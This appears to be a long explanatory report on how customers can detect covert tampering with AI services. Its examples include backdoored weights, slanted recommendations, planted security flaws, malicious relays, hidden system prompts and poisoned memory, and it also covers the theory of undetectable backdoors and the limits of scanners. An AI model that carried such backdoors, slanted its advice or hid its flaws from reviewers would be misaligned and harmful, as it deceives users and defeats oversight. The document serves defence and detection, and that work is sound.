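| DeepSeek-R1 | Weights | Certain customers named in the prompt, such as Falun Gong | More refusals, and apparently more security flaws | CrowdStrike, by giving R1 the same tasks for different customers |
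| Mada's repair models | Weights | Anyone repairing Linux kernel code | One added line | Mada, who had trained them to add it |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Anyone who asked the bot on X | Remarks about "white genocide" | Users, within hours, from public replies |
| Anthropic's faults, 2025 | Routing and choice of tokens | A varying share of users | Worse answers | Users complained, and engineers found the causes weeks later |
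| Eclypsium's attack | Weights in a server's memory | Users of the altered model | A forecast about Taiwan, medical advice | Eclypsium, which had made the change |
| Relays on the open market | Relay | Customers of nine relays | Malicious code in responses | Liu and colleagues, by running the responses in isolation |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Memory | Readers who clicked | Possibly which companies the assistant favours | Microsoft, by searching links in email |
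| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Future updates | The Pentagon | Nothing, as far as anyone has shown | Nobody |

Most of those who found the deviations could run checks that an ordinary customer cannot. CrowdStrike could remove the customer from the prompt and run the task again, and Microsoft could search other people's email traffic for links. Users did report the problems with Grok and Anthropic, but Grok's remarks were wildly off topic, and Anthropic had enough users for the complaints to stand out eventually. No customer in these cases read one reasonable answer and worked out that somebody had slanted it. The table also omits deviations that nobody has found, which cannot be counted.

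### One answer and nothing beside it

Marlow Dairy's buyer sees a case for Corvo, but not the answer the unaltered model would have given. In Communications of the ACM's *When LLMs Learn to Lie*, the Harvard computer scientist Himabindu Lakkaraju says, "You don't see anything beyond what the system shows you." A search engine user can at least scroll down to lower-ranked results.

Asking the assistant again doesn't help much. If somebody has altered the service, both answers come from the same altered distribution Q, and the buyer may take the agreement between them as confirmation.

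Omissions are also hard to notice without a reference output, because a reviewer checks only the sentences on the page. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, found that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with. But they could judge only the ideas the assistant offered. Marlow's buyer might likewise agree with every sentence about Corvo and not notice that the paragraph on Arden's quick delivery is missing.

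### How many answers a comparison takes

Suppose Marlow could get reference outputs after all. Unaltered answers also vary, so it would have to compare two groups of answers and decide whether the difference between them could be chance. The number of answers it needs in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of some feature, such as a security flaw, in the unaltered and altered answers. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a test of two identical services raises a false alarm one time in twenty. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%.

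| What Marlow counts | Unaltered | Altered | Answers per group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations of Corvo, strong slant | 30% | 65% | 28 |
| Recommendations of Corvo, weak slant | 30% | 35% | about 1,370 |
| Flawed programs, CrowdStrike's rates for R1 | 19% | 27.2% | about 410 |
| Flawed programs, rare flaws | 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |

Halving the difference between two rates roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. CrowdStrike had 250 answers for each customer. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, an experiment of that size would have only about a 59% chance of producing a statistically significant result. A customer repeating the comparison at the same scale could easily miss a real effect.

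Detecting a strong slant towards Corvo would take only 28 answers per group, which Marlow could collect in an afternoon. But Marlow asks only once a year, when it buys bottle caps.

These numbers hold only if someone can count the flaws correctly. If a judge misclassifies 9% of flawed programs and 9% of sound ones, roughly as CrowdStrike's judge did, distinguishing a true flaw rate of 19% from one of 27.2% takes about 690 answers per group.

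The formula also treats every answer as independent, and repeated answers to one task are not. A model that forgets a login check once will probably forget it again when it gets the same task. With m answers per task, statisticians multiply the required number by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same task. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With five answers per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 410 answers become 1,230, spread over 246 tasks. Giving both groups the same tasks recovers much of this loss, because a difficult task is difficult for both. It does not make the tasks more varied, though, and a thousand answers about payment notifications still provide evidence only about payment notifications.

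### Tests that never meet the target condition

A larger sample helps only if some of the questions trigger the altered behaviour. If a share t of the questions do, a difference of δ shrinks to tδ across the whole test, and the number of answers needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/t². Suppose R1's flaw rate rose from 19% to 27.2% only for Marlow, and only one test question in a hundred mentioned Marlow. The test would need about 3.6 million answers per group.

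If none of the questions meets the condition, as with published benchmarks that never mention Marlow, the chance of an alarm stays at the 5% false alarm rate, whether the tester collects 400 answers or 4 million.

Sensible precautions can accidentally remove the target condition from a test. To protect its business, Marlow might replace its own name with "Company A" before sending test questions to a new assistant, or hire a consultant who tests the service from the consultant's account. The questions most likely to meet the condition are the ones Marlow's staff ask in their daily work, and nobody counts the answers to those questions or compares them with anything.

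### Complaints from a single dairy

A provider may receive no complaints about a change that affects only Marlow. Suppose one in a hundred people who get worse answers complains. A fault that affects 10,000 people then produces about 100 complaints. If the fault affects only the five people at Marlow who use the assistant, the chance of any complaint is about 5%.

Marlow could also ask other dairies what their assistants recommend. But those dairies are its competitors, and for the comparison to be useful, they and Marlow would have to share their suppliers' offers and their reasons for choosing one over another.

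### An innocent explanation each time

A recommendation of Corvo is slightly more likely if somebody has tampered with the assistant, so it is some evidence of tampering. In the running example, the altered assistant recommends Corvo 65% of the time and the unaltered one 30%. Suppose the buyer starts out thinking that there is one chance in 1,000 of tampering. After one recommendation of Corvo, Bayes' rule gives

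(0.001 × 0.65) / (0.001 × 0.65 + 0.999 × 0.30) ≈ 0.0022,

or about one in 460. A reasonable buyer would still think that Corvo had simply made a good offer.

Nine such recommendations in a row, each on a separate and equally close comparison, would bring the chance to about one half. But the buyer can calculate this only if they know that the unaltered model recommends Corvo 30% of the time. If the model had learned in training to favour Corvo's name, as Chu and Hou's models had with real skincare brands, nine recommendations in a row would be unremarkable.

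Plain errors don't necessarily arouse suspicion either. A reviewer who finds a missing security check in a program will probably add it and move on without learning why the model left it out.

### A Chinese ship's cargo

During the war in Iran, a false chatbot answer almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. CNN published the story on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest retelling.

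An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined public sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

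The episode involved several obstacles to detection, even though there was no sign of an attacker. The officers who received the report had no other version to compare it with. The claim was typical of intelligence reports, and the second use of AI had put it in a form that commanders are used to trusting.

The account rests on anonymous sources, the Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. It was also unclear whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. If somebody had planted the answer, the obvious explanation would still have been a chatbot error.

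### The odds for a reviewer

Many organisations rely on a person to read what the model writes. Suppose that somebody has altered a share r of the answers, and that a reviewer recognises a share d of the altered ones as suspicious. The chance that a reviewer who reads k answers catches at least one is

1 − (1 − rd)ᵏ.

If one answer in a hundred is altered and a reviewer recognises one altered answer in five, the reviewer has about an 18% chance of catching at least one by reading 100 answers. A reviewer who recognised every altered answer would still have only a 63% chance, because 100 randomly chosen answers often include no altered ones. For a 95% chance, the first reviewer would have to read about 1,500 answers and the second about 300.

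The formula treats each altered answer as an independent chance of detection. If the alterations are all of one type, a reviewer who misses the first will tend to miss the rest, so the formula overstates the chance of detecting any. In the extreme case, where one reviewer in five recognises all of them and the other four recognise none, the chance of detecting at least one within 100 answers falls from 18% to about 13%.

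Reviewers also flag sound answers. If a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of unaltered answers, 100 answers will produce about five false alarms and 0.2 correct flags, so only about one flag in 26 will be right. A manager who investigates the first dozen flags and finds nothing will probably ask the reviewer to stop.

### Clinicians with wrong advice

In practice, d depends on the reader and the error. Medicine has the best experiments, and the closest to a covert alteration is the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the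 researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given altered ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If this difference came entirely from the three altered cases, accuracy in those cases was about 29 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the altered advice may have been larger.

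The trial was small, and because its cases were fictitious, the physicians could not examine patients or order tests. The errors were also clinically significant, which should make them easier to catch than a slightly biased comparison of suppliers.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, examined what makes wrong advice convincing. They had 46 physicians answer questions about skin diseases, first alone and then after seeing an assistant's answer with its sources. The assistant raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

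In 48 decisions, the physician's initial answer was right and the assistant's was wrong. When physicians thought that none of the cited sources supported the assistant, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they did so in only 8 of 23. These physicians had already written down their own answer, so they had more to compare the advice with than most customers do.

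The groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random, so wrong answers with an apparently good source may have come up on harder questions. Still, the result is worrying if someone plants documents, because a planted document serves as the source for its own false claim.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced much larger losses. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An attacker who leaves most answers unaltered builds trust similarly, although a sensible attacker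 would alter fewer than 30% of them.

Other studies are more encouraging. In a randomised trial with pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 of these met its strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since a pathologist can also be wrong without the AI's influence. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical model, and cardiologists overseeing the model identified hallucinations most of the time.

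One of the hallucinations was a finding that the patient's heart scan report did not explicitly state. A cardiologist can discover this by reading the report, just as Marlow's buyer can read Arden's offer and see that delivery does not take 100 days. AMIE also corrected itself when the cardiologists asked about a hallucination, but someone who altered a model on purpose could presumably train it not to correct itself.

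The difference between the pathologists and the radiologists is harder to explain, because both groups could see the images. The radiologists' task may have left more room for judgement, since they had to assign each mammogram to one of several graded categories. If so, people resist wrong advice least when several answers look defensible, which is also when a deviation can be plausible.

### Shoppers and writers

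Unlike a clinician's error, a slanted recommendation often can't be checked against a correct answer, so experiments on advertising and opinion are closer to Marlow's situation.

In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had perceived any bias or steering. Only 22.3% said yes when the assistant had openly tried to persuade them, and 14.6% when it had been instructed to hide the steering. Of those who noticed, 80.1% in the open condition and 68.0% in the concealed one correctly identified promoted books, so the difficulty was in noticing at all. Asking directly about bias also gave participants a strong hint that Marlow's buyer would not get.

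*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found something similar with advertisements inside chatbot answers. Depending on the condition, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of the participants asked about a "sponsored" icon had not noticed it.

Writing assistants can influence people who reject their suggestions. Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments on this, with 2,582 participants, in Science Advances in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had an autocomplete tool that favoured testing, and some read a list of the tool's arguments before they began.

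People who used the tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. This shift was larger than the effect of reading the list, and it also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the tool's words. In the second experiment, with 1,097 people and four other topics, the researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier and could confirm that those opinions changed. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants with AI support called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

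Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift, and the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop likewise had little effect. Warnings did help in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, where participants classified tissue samples with a biased AI's recommendations and later without them. That task had correct answers, unlike questions of opinion such as standardised testing, so warned participants could check the AI's recommendations.

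Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions only in the short term, so the shift may have faded within days. Even so, their results and the bookshop suggest that the 20% in the reviewer calculation is not too pessimistic for a well-made slant, at least among people with no special reason to be suspicious.

### Too small to notice, too small to matter?

If Marlow cannot tell slanted advice from honest advice, perhaps it has lost very little. For example, by buying two million bottle caps from Corvo instead of Arden, Marlow saves €200 but waits two more days and gets about 2,000 more rejected caps. If the slanted advice had favoured a clearly worse supplier, somebody at the bottling line would have noticed.

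Salvi and colleagues' participants didn't seem to mind their choices either. After choosing a book, they could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. When they learned about the steering, that share fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions, so most of those who had wanted the book still did. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so a steered reader got, on average, a book about as good as the others.

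But the deviation in that experiment was large, nearly tripling the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The researchers could see this because they had about 400 people in each condition, whereas each participant saw only one conversation. A change can be large across many decisions and invisible in any one of them, so the objection is wrong that an effect nobody noticed must be small.

The loss can also fall on someone who never sees the conversation and so cannot complain about it. The slant towards Corvo barely harms Marlow, but it cuts Arden's chance of a €24,000 order from 60% to 25%, an expected loss of €8,400.

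For a customer that makes many similar decisions and measures the results, the objection is stronger. Larger deviations do more damage per decision but are easier to detect, so the customer should find the worst ones fairly soon. Smaller deviations take longer to detect and can do more harm in total before then. By the time a company has the 3,800 programs it needs to tell a flaw rate of 3% from one of 2%, it has about 38 extra flaws. Telling 2.1% from 2% takes about 315,000 programs, and by then there are about 315 extra flaws.

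Planted flaws are more dangerous than ordinary ones because somebody may already know where they are. An ordinary flaw is harmless until an attacker finds it, and many are never found, so a company that already lives with about 6,300 of them would hardly be troubled by 315 more of the same kind. An attacker who plants several flaws, however, needs only one to survive. If a company's software contains five planted flaws and its reviewers independently have an 80% chance of finding each, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Finding the others would help much more if the reviewers realised that somebody had planted them, but they will probably fix them as ordinary bugs.

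Small shifts can also add up across people. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the writing experiments, told Science News that changing the result of an election may take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. His team did not measure votes, and an election is a much larger target than one organisation. A closer case would be a trade union whose members use the same slanted assistant to draft their views on a pay offer. If the vote were close, small changes in members' views could change the result.

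Some choices are made only once. Suppose a ministry has decided to evacuate its staff from Taiwan if the risk of an invasion within a year exceeds 20%, and an altered model gives 22% where the unaltered one would have given 18%. No analyst would object to either figure, but the ministry would evacuate its staff only at 22%. The choice about the ship was also made only once, and a second boarding would not have given anyone a better sample.

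## What a customer can check

A customer who cannot recognise a slanted answer by reading it can still check where the answer came from, whether the model has a backdoor, and whether other customers get the same advice. Most of these checks cover only some of the four places where someone could interfere: the model before delivery, the running service, the connection and the context.

### Is it the promised model?

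If Marlow Dairy downloads a model, it can check the developer's signature. The developer calculates a hash of every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Marlow then recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. The manifest has to include more than the weights, because Fogel and colleagues hid their instructions in the chat template.

A signature protects the files only on their way from the developer to the customer. It is still valid if somebody poisoned the weights before the developer signed them. It doesn't cover the copy in a server's memory, which Eclypsium altered, or anything in the context.

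For a program on somebody else's machine, the equivalent check is attestation. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area that even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The hardware calculates a hash of the program, called its measurement, and signs it with a key that the customer can trace to the manufacturer. The attested relay that Xie and colleagues built uses this as follows:

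1. The operator publishes the relay's source code and records a signed description of it in a public log.
2. The customer, or a coding agent working for the customer, reads the code, builds the program from it and stores the resulting measurement.
3. At the start of a session, the customer's software sends a fresh random number. The enclave returns a signed document containing the measurement, that number and a hash of the connection's certificate.
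4. The software sends the customer's request only if all three match.

The random number stops the operator from reusing an old document, and the certificate shows that the connection ends in the enclave. For small requests, the relay added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, 3.7 of which an ordinary relay would also add. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. Both delays are negligible when a model call takes about a second.

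Attestation proves which program is running, but somebody still has to judge whether that program is trustworthy. Xie and colleagues kept the part of their relay that handles messages to 851 lines so that a customer could review it. When they planted ten flaws in a small test version, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. A malicious operator would probably hide a flaw better than they did. The relay also protects only the connection and, like provider-signed responses, depends on the provider and the model being trustworthy.

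Checking the provider is harder because large models don't fit in most enclaves. The enclave Jin and colleagues used had 16 GB of memory. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the weights, but proving a single token from a 13-billion-parameter model can take up to 15 minutes. Jin and colleagues therefore check samples of the calculation, which they call auditable inference.

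The provider first publishes a hash of the model's weights. A model processes its input in successive layers, which the system groups into blocks. While the model answers Marlow, the provider records the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends Marlow their hashes, so it cannot rewrite the record afterwards. Marlow then picks a block at random. An enclave on the provider's side loads that block's weights and recorded input, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the recorded output. Marlow learns whether they match but never sees the weights.

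| Model | Extra time per request | Data stored per request | Time per check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–14% | 0.8–3.8 MB | 6–13 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 7–15% | 0.9–3.2 MB | 18–27 seconds |

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, which can be divided into eight blocks of four. If somebody had altered one block for all of Marlow's requests, n random checks would find the change with probability 1 − (7/8)ⁿ. Marlow would need 23 checks for a 95% chance of finding it, which would take about five minutes of computing. If only one request in 100 used the altered block, Marlow would need about 2,400 checks and eight hours. A change limited to Marlow's account is no harder to find than one that affects everybody, because Marlow checks its own requests.

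Two machines rarely produce exactly the same numbers, so the enclave has to tolerate small differences. Jin and colleagues found that with the 16-bit number format common in AI, an attacker could hide a harmful change within this tolerance, although calculating one while the customer waits would be difficult. They recommend at least 32 bits, but their experiments used 16 by default, so a reliable check may have a higher overhead than the table shows.

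Auditable inference checks the running service, but it doesn't detect a backdoor already in the weights when the provider published the hash. The customer must also know the input, so a provider would have to disclose any secret system prompt. A check of the model's layers alone would not have caught Anthropic's dropped tokens, because that fault occurred later, when the service picked a token from the model's probabilities.

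Both methods need the operator's or provider's cooperation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) makes the same point about trusted hardware in general. Without that cooperation, a customer has only the text of the answers, which can be enough to detect a cheaper model sold under another model's name.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes such an audit for services that run open-weight models. The auditor runs the claimed model on their own computer and calculates how surprising each token of a returned answer is to it. The surprisal s of a token is −log of the probability the model gave it. H is the surprisal the model would expect at that point, and σ² is its variance. The score for the whole answer is

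z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²).

Typical answers from the claimed model score around zero. Another model's answers often contain tokens that the claimed model would hardly ever choose, so some of them score above 3. The auditor counts the answers that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest service would produce. Honest services differ in how randomly they choose tokens, so the auditor first adjusts for this setting across the whole batch.

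The audit's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 services that appeared honest. The researchers also simulated providers that secretly answered a tenth of requests with a different model. With 200 requests, the audit detected these providers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one of these the audit detected nothing. Two older methods, including Model Equality Testing, detected nothing in the main comparison, but the new method's developers had adapted them for it. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees.

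This is good evidence that customers can catch many cheap substitutes, but the method would be nearly useless against slanted advice. It looks for answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write, and Marlow's unaltered model already recommends Corvo 30% of the time, so a recommendation of Corvo would not stand out. The audit also counts a provider's default system prompt as a legitimate setting, so it could easily pass a service whose hidden prompt favours Corvo. It needs the claimed model's weights too, which rules out closed models such as Claude. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* adds that a dishonest provider can try to recognise audit questions and answer those properly.

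### Is the model clean?

A genuine model can still have a backdoor. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that can detect backdoors in open-weight models without being given the trigger. The paper behind it, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), reports that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. Simple prompts can often make such a model repeat these examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests phrases that recur in this text. A real trigger changes the model's internal attention patterns and, as The Hacker News (2026) explains, makes its output much less random.

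According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. For backdoors that produced insecure code, it found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. False alarms are less serious here because the usual response is to discard the model, as AI News points out, and a customer can often download another.

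A fixed output is much easier to detect than a slant, because a model altered to give one writes the same sentence nearly every time the trigger is present. Marlow's altered assistant has a slant but still recommends all three suppliers, and the entropy, or randomness, of its recommendations falls only from 1.30 to 1.24 bits. The tests in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on an American government research programme, have a similar limitation. They used language models with fixed outputs, which answered one random sentence with another.

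Triggers based on a topic are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's central assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger defined by its meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared many techniques on one benchmark and found that some could flag a poisoned model but none could reliably reveal what the backdoor did.

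Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, are an alternative to finding a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a controlled experiment in which they detected almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Like the scanner, probes need access to the model's internals, so a customer who rents a model can use neither. Both also check only the model itself, and a model that passes can still read a planted memory or send its answer through a relay that alters it.

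Mathematics also limits what any scanner can guarantee. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve the loan" and "refuse it".

One theorem shows that an attacker can alter a model in a way that a tester cannot feasibly detect by querying it alone. The attacker takes any classifier h and builds a version h̃ that checks whether small details of the input, such as the last digits of its numbers, form a valid digital signature. If they do, h̃ gives the attacker's chosen answer. A tester without the secret key cannot feasibly produce such a signature, and so cannot feasibly find an input on which h and h̃ differ. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption internet security already relies on.

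The theorem about a tester who can read all the weights and the training data is narrower. It covers simple networks in which most of the weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a subtly altered distribution. For every test D that runs in a feasible time,

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

Here D = 1 means that the test calls the model backdoored, and λ is the security parameter, which works like the length of a key. negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1/λᵏ for every k, so the test flags a clean model almost exactly as often as a backdoored one. For the main type of network, the proof relies on the assumption that no efficient program can solve continuous learning with errors, a problem that involves finding a hidden direction in noisy data. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe this, but nobody has proved it.

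These theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but not that ordinary ones are undetectable. Models backdoored by fine-tuning often leak their poisoning data, which is why Microsoft's scanner can work. The theorem about inspecting a model's weights does not cover large language models. The theorem about testing a model with questions does not rule out an expert examining its internals and finding the component that checks signatures.

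Their triggers also differ from the one that matters most to Marlow, because only the attacker can write a valid signature, while Marlow's staff type "Marlow Dairy" every day. If that name changes the answers, Marlow already has an input that reveals the difference. Corvo could avoid this by using a signature as the trigger and hiding it in the part numbers of its own offer, but it would first have to get the altered model to Marlow.

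### Do other customers get the same answers?

Paired testing means sending the same task twice with one thing changed and comparing the answers. CrowdStrike did this by varying the customer descriptions it gave DeepSeek-R1. For Marlow, the obvious things to change are its name and its account.

Suppose Marlow takes last year's bottle-cap question, with the three offers attached, and sends it 50 times in each of four versions. It keeps its usual system prompt and changes only the name and the account. These invented results show how often the assistant recommends Corvo:

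| | Marlow's name | An invented dairy's name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marlow's own account | 33 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| An unrelated account | 15 of 50 | 16 of 50 |

Marlow's account got a recommendation for Corvo 65 times in 100, and the unrelated account got one 31 times in 100, a difference of about 4.8 standard errors. The name made no difference, with Corvo recommended 48 times in 100 either way. So the cause is probably something tied to the account, such as a planted memory, a relay that only Marlow uses or a setting at the provider.

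Marlow can narrow this down by removing one thing at a time. If the figure drops to about 30% when Marlow switches off the assistant's memory, the saved entries are the likely cause. If it drops only when Marlow connects to the provider directly, the likely cause is the relay. If neither step changes anything, the main remaining possibility is the provider's service. If the results had changed with the name on both accounts, Marlow would have suspected a backdoor in the weights or an instruction in the provider's system prompt.

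Marlow should also send the question to another developer's model. If that model recommends Corvo 30% of the time, while the first supplier's model recommends it 65% of the time in all four groups, the first model may simply be biased towards Corvo. Swapping Arden's and Corvo's names on the offers helps to settle this. A model that relies on the figures should then recommend "Corvo", which now has Arden's figures, about 60% of the time and "Arden" about 30%. If it recommends "Arden" far less often than that, it is responding to the names.

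Paired testing has several weaknesses, but it is the only check here that can reveal interference at any of the four places, because it compares the answers themselves.

Two models can share the same slant if their developers trained them on the same web pages, or if one learned from the other's answers, as the smaller version of R1 did. Two products with different names may also run on the same model. In these cases, agreement between suppliers doesn't show that their answers are free of slant.

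A test also fails if both versions meet a target condition that the tester doesn't know about. Mada's models recognised Linux code by its file paths and style, so deleting a name would not have prevented this. The Hacker News reports that even an approximate version of a trigger can activate a backdoor. It is therefore safer to write the comparison for a different dairy, with its own address, letterhead and file names, than to black out "Marlow" in the original.

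A difference between accounts can have an innocent explanation too. If Marlow's assistant has a stored note that the bottling line must never stop, it should recommend fast suppliers more often than an assistant without that note. Marlow has to give both accounts the same facts before it can interpret any difference.

Finally, whoever is altering the outputs may recognise the test. Fifty identical questions in an hour don't look like ordinary work, and one of the relays that Liu and colleagues examined behaved well for its first 50 requests. Marlow could mix the test questions with its normal traffic over several weeks. It only needs to test the few kinds of question where a slant would be expensive, and it can reuse past cases instead of waiting for the next purchase.

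### Limiting the damage

None of these checks is certain to find a deviation, so a customer should also prepare for one they miss. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, nobody could tell which code the compromised model had poisoned. Good logs can reduce this problem. For each answer, Marlow could keep the full prompt, the retrieved documents, the memories in use, the model's name and version, and the path the request took. If it later discovers that a relay was dishonest from March to May, it can list the affected decisions and ask the same questions again elsewhere.

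Marlow has to keep the logs on its own systems, because a relay that rewrites answers can also rewrite its records of them. They will show only what arrives, so they cannot reveal a provider's hidden system prompt. Logs also collect confidential material in one place, and Marlow should not give them to an AI assistant for review without safeguards, as the attacks on security logs showed. It also helps to review the list of saved memories, though a reviewer may miss a plausible false entry.

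For important decisions, it helps to settle on a method before seeing the model's recommendation. Marlow might decide that each rejected cap costs €0.20 in lost time and that each day of waiting costs €150 in extra stock. For two million caps, the totals are then:

| Supplier | Price | Rejected caps | Waiting | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arden | €24,000 | €1,200 | €1,500 | €26,700 |
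| Brisk | €21,600 | €2,000 | €3,150 | €26,750 |
| Corvo | €23,800 | €1,600 | €1,800 | €27,200 |

The assistant can still copy the figures from the offers, because a person can check those in a minute. If it then recommends Corvo, which comes last in the calculation, the buyer has a reason to ask why. The calculation may have left out a good argument for Corvo. This approach works less well when nobody can write down a formula, as with the risk of an invasion of Taiwan, but analysts can at least record their own estimate before they read the model's.

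If a customer asks two models the same question once each, a disagreement between them is very weak evidence of tampering. Two unaltered models that each recommend Arden 60% of the time, Brisk 10% and Corvo 30% will disagree 54% of the time by chance. If one of them has the slant towards Corvo, they will disagree about 65% of the time. A disagreement does show that the choice is close enough to leave to a person. An attacker who wants to control the outcome then has to influence either that person or both models.

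### Official guidance

Official guidance covers much of this in general terms. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the American standards agency NIST asks organisations to monitor third-party AI components, including pre-trained models, and to plan for failures in high-risk ones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its Guidelines for Secure AI System Development with American and other agencies the same year. The guidelines recommend that developers share hashes or signatures of their model files, and that organisations using outside components be ready to switch to an alternative for critical systems.

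*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a more recent report by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, draws on a workshop and a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations. Of the respondents, 78% said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said it had changed vendors over trust or compliance. The respondents were about to attend a workshop on this subject and are not a representative sample, but they included staff of banks, defence companies and security firms, which probably know more about their suppliers than most organisations do.

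The study recommends that buyers set clear security requirements in contracts with AI services and test models and datasets before using them. It also recommends AI bills of materials, which list the models, datasets and other components in a system. It advises logging the activity of outside services to detect unusual behaviour, controlling access to them, and preventing staff from adding unapproved ones.

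These measures are sensible against hidden components and stolen passwords but offer less protection against slanted answers, because a bill of materials lists a poisoned model under its correct name, and a recommendation of Corvo looks like normal activity in a log. The study itself says that buyers find it hard to get assurance from suppliers because metrics and standards are lacking.

Banerjee and Aarne consider all the main technical approaches to protecting AI integrity significantly underdeveloped, and want NIST to write voluntary frameworks with concrete guidance. Until then, buyers have to negotiate specific terms themselves. Marlow could ask its supplier for advance notice of changes to the model or the system prompt, the option to stay on a fixed version, a list of every company that handles its requests, and permission to run paired tests from a second account.
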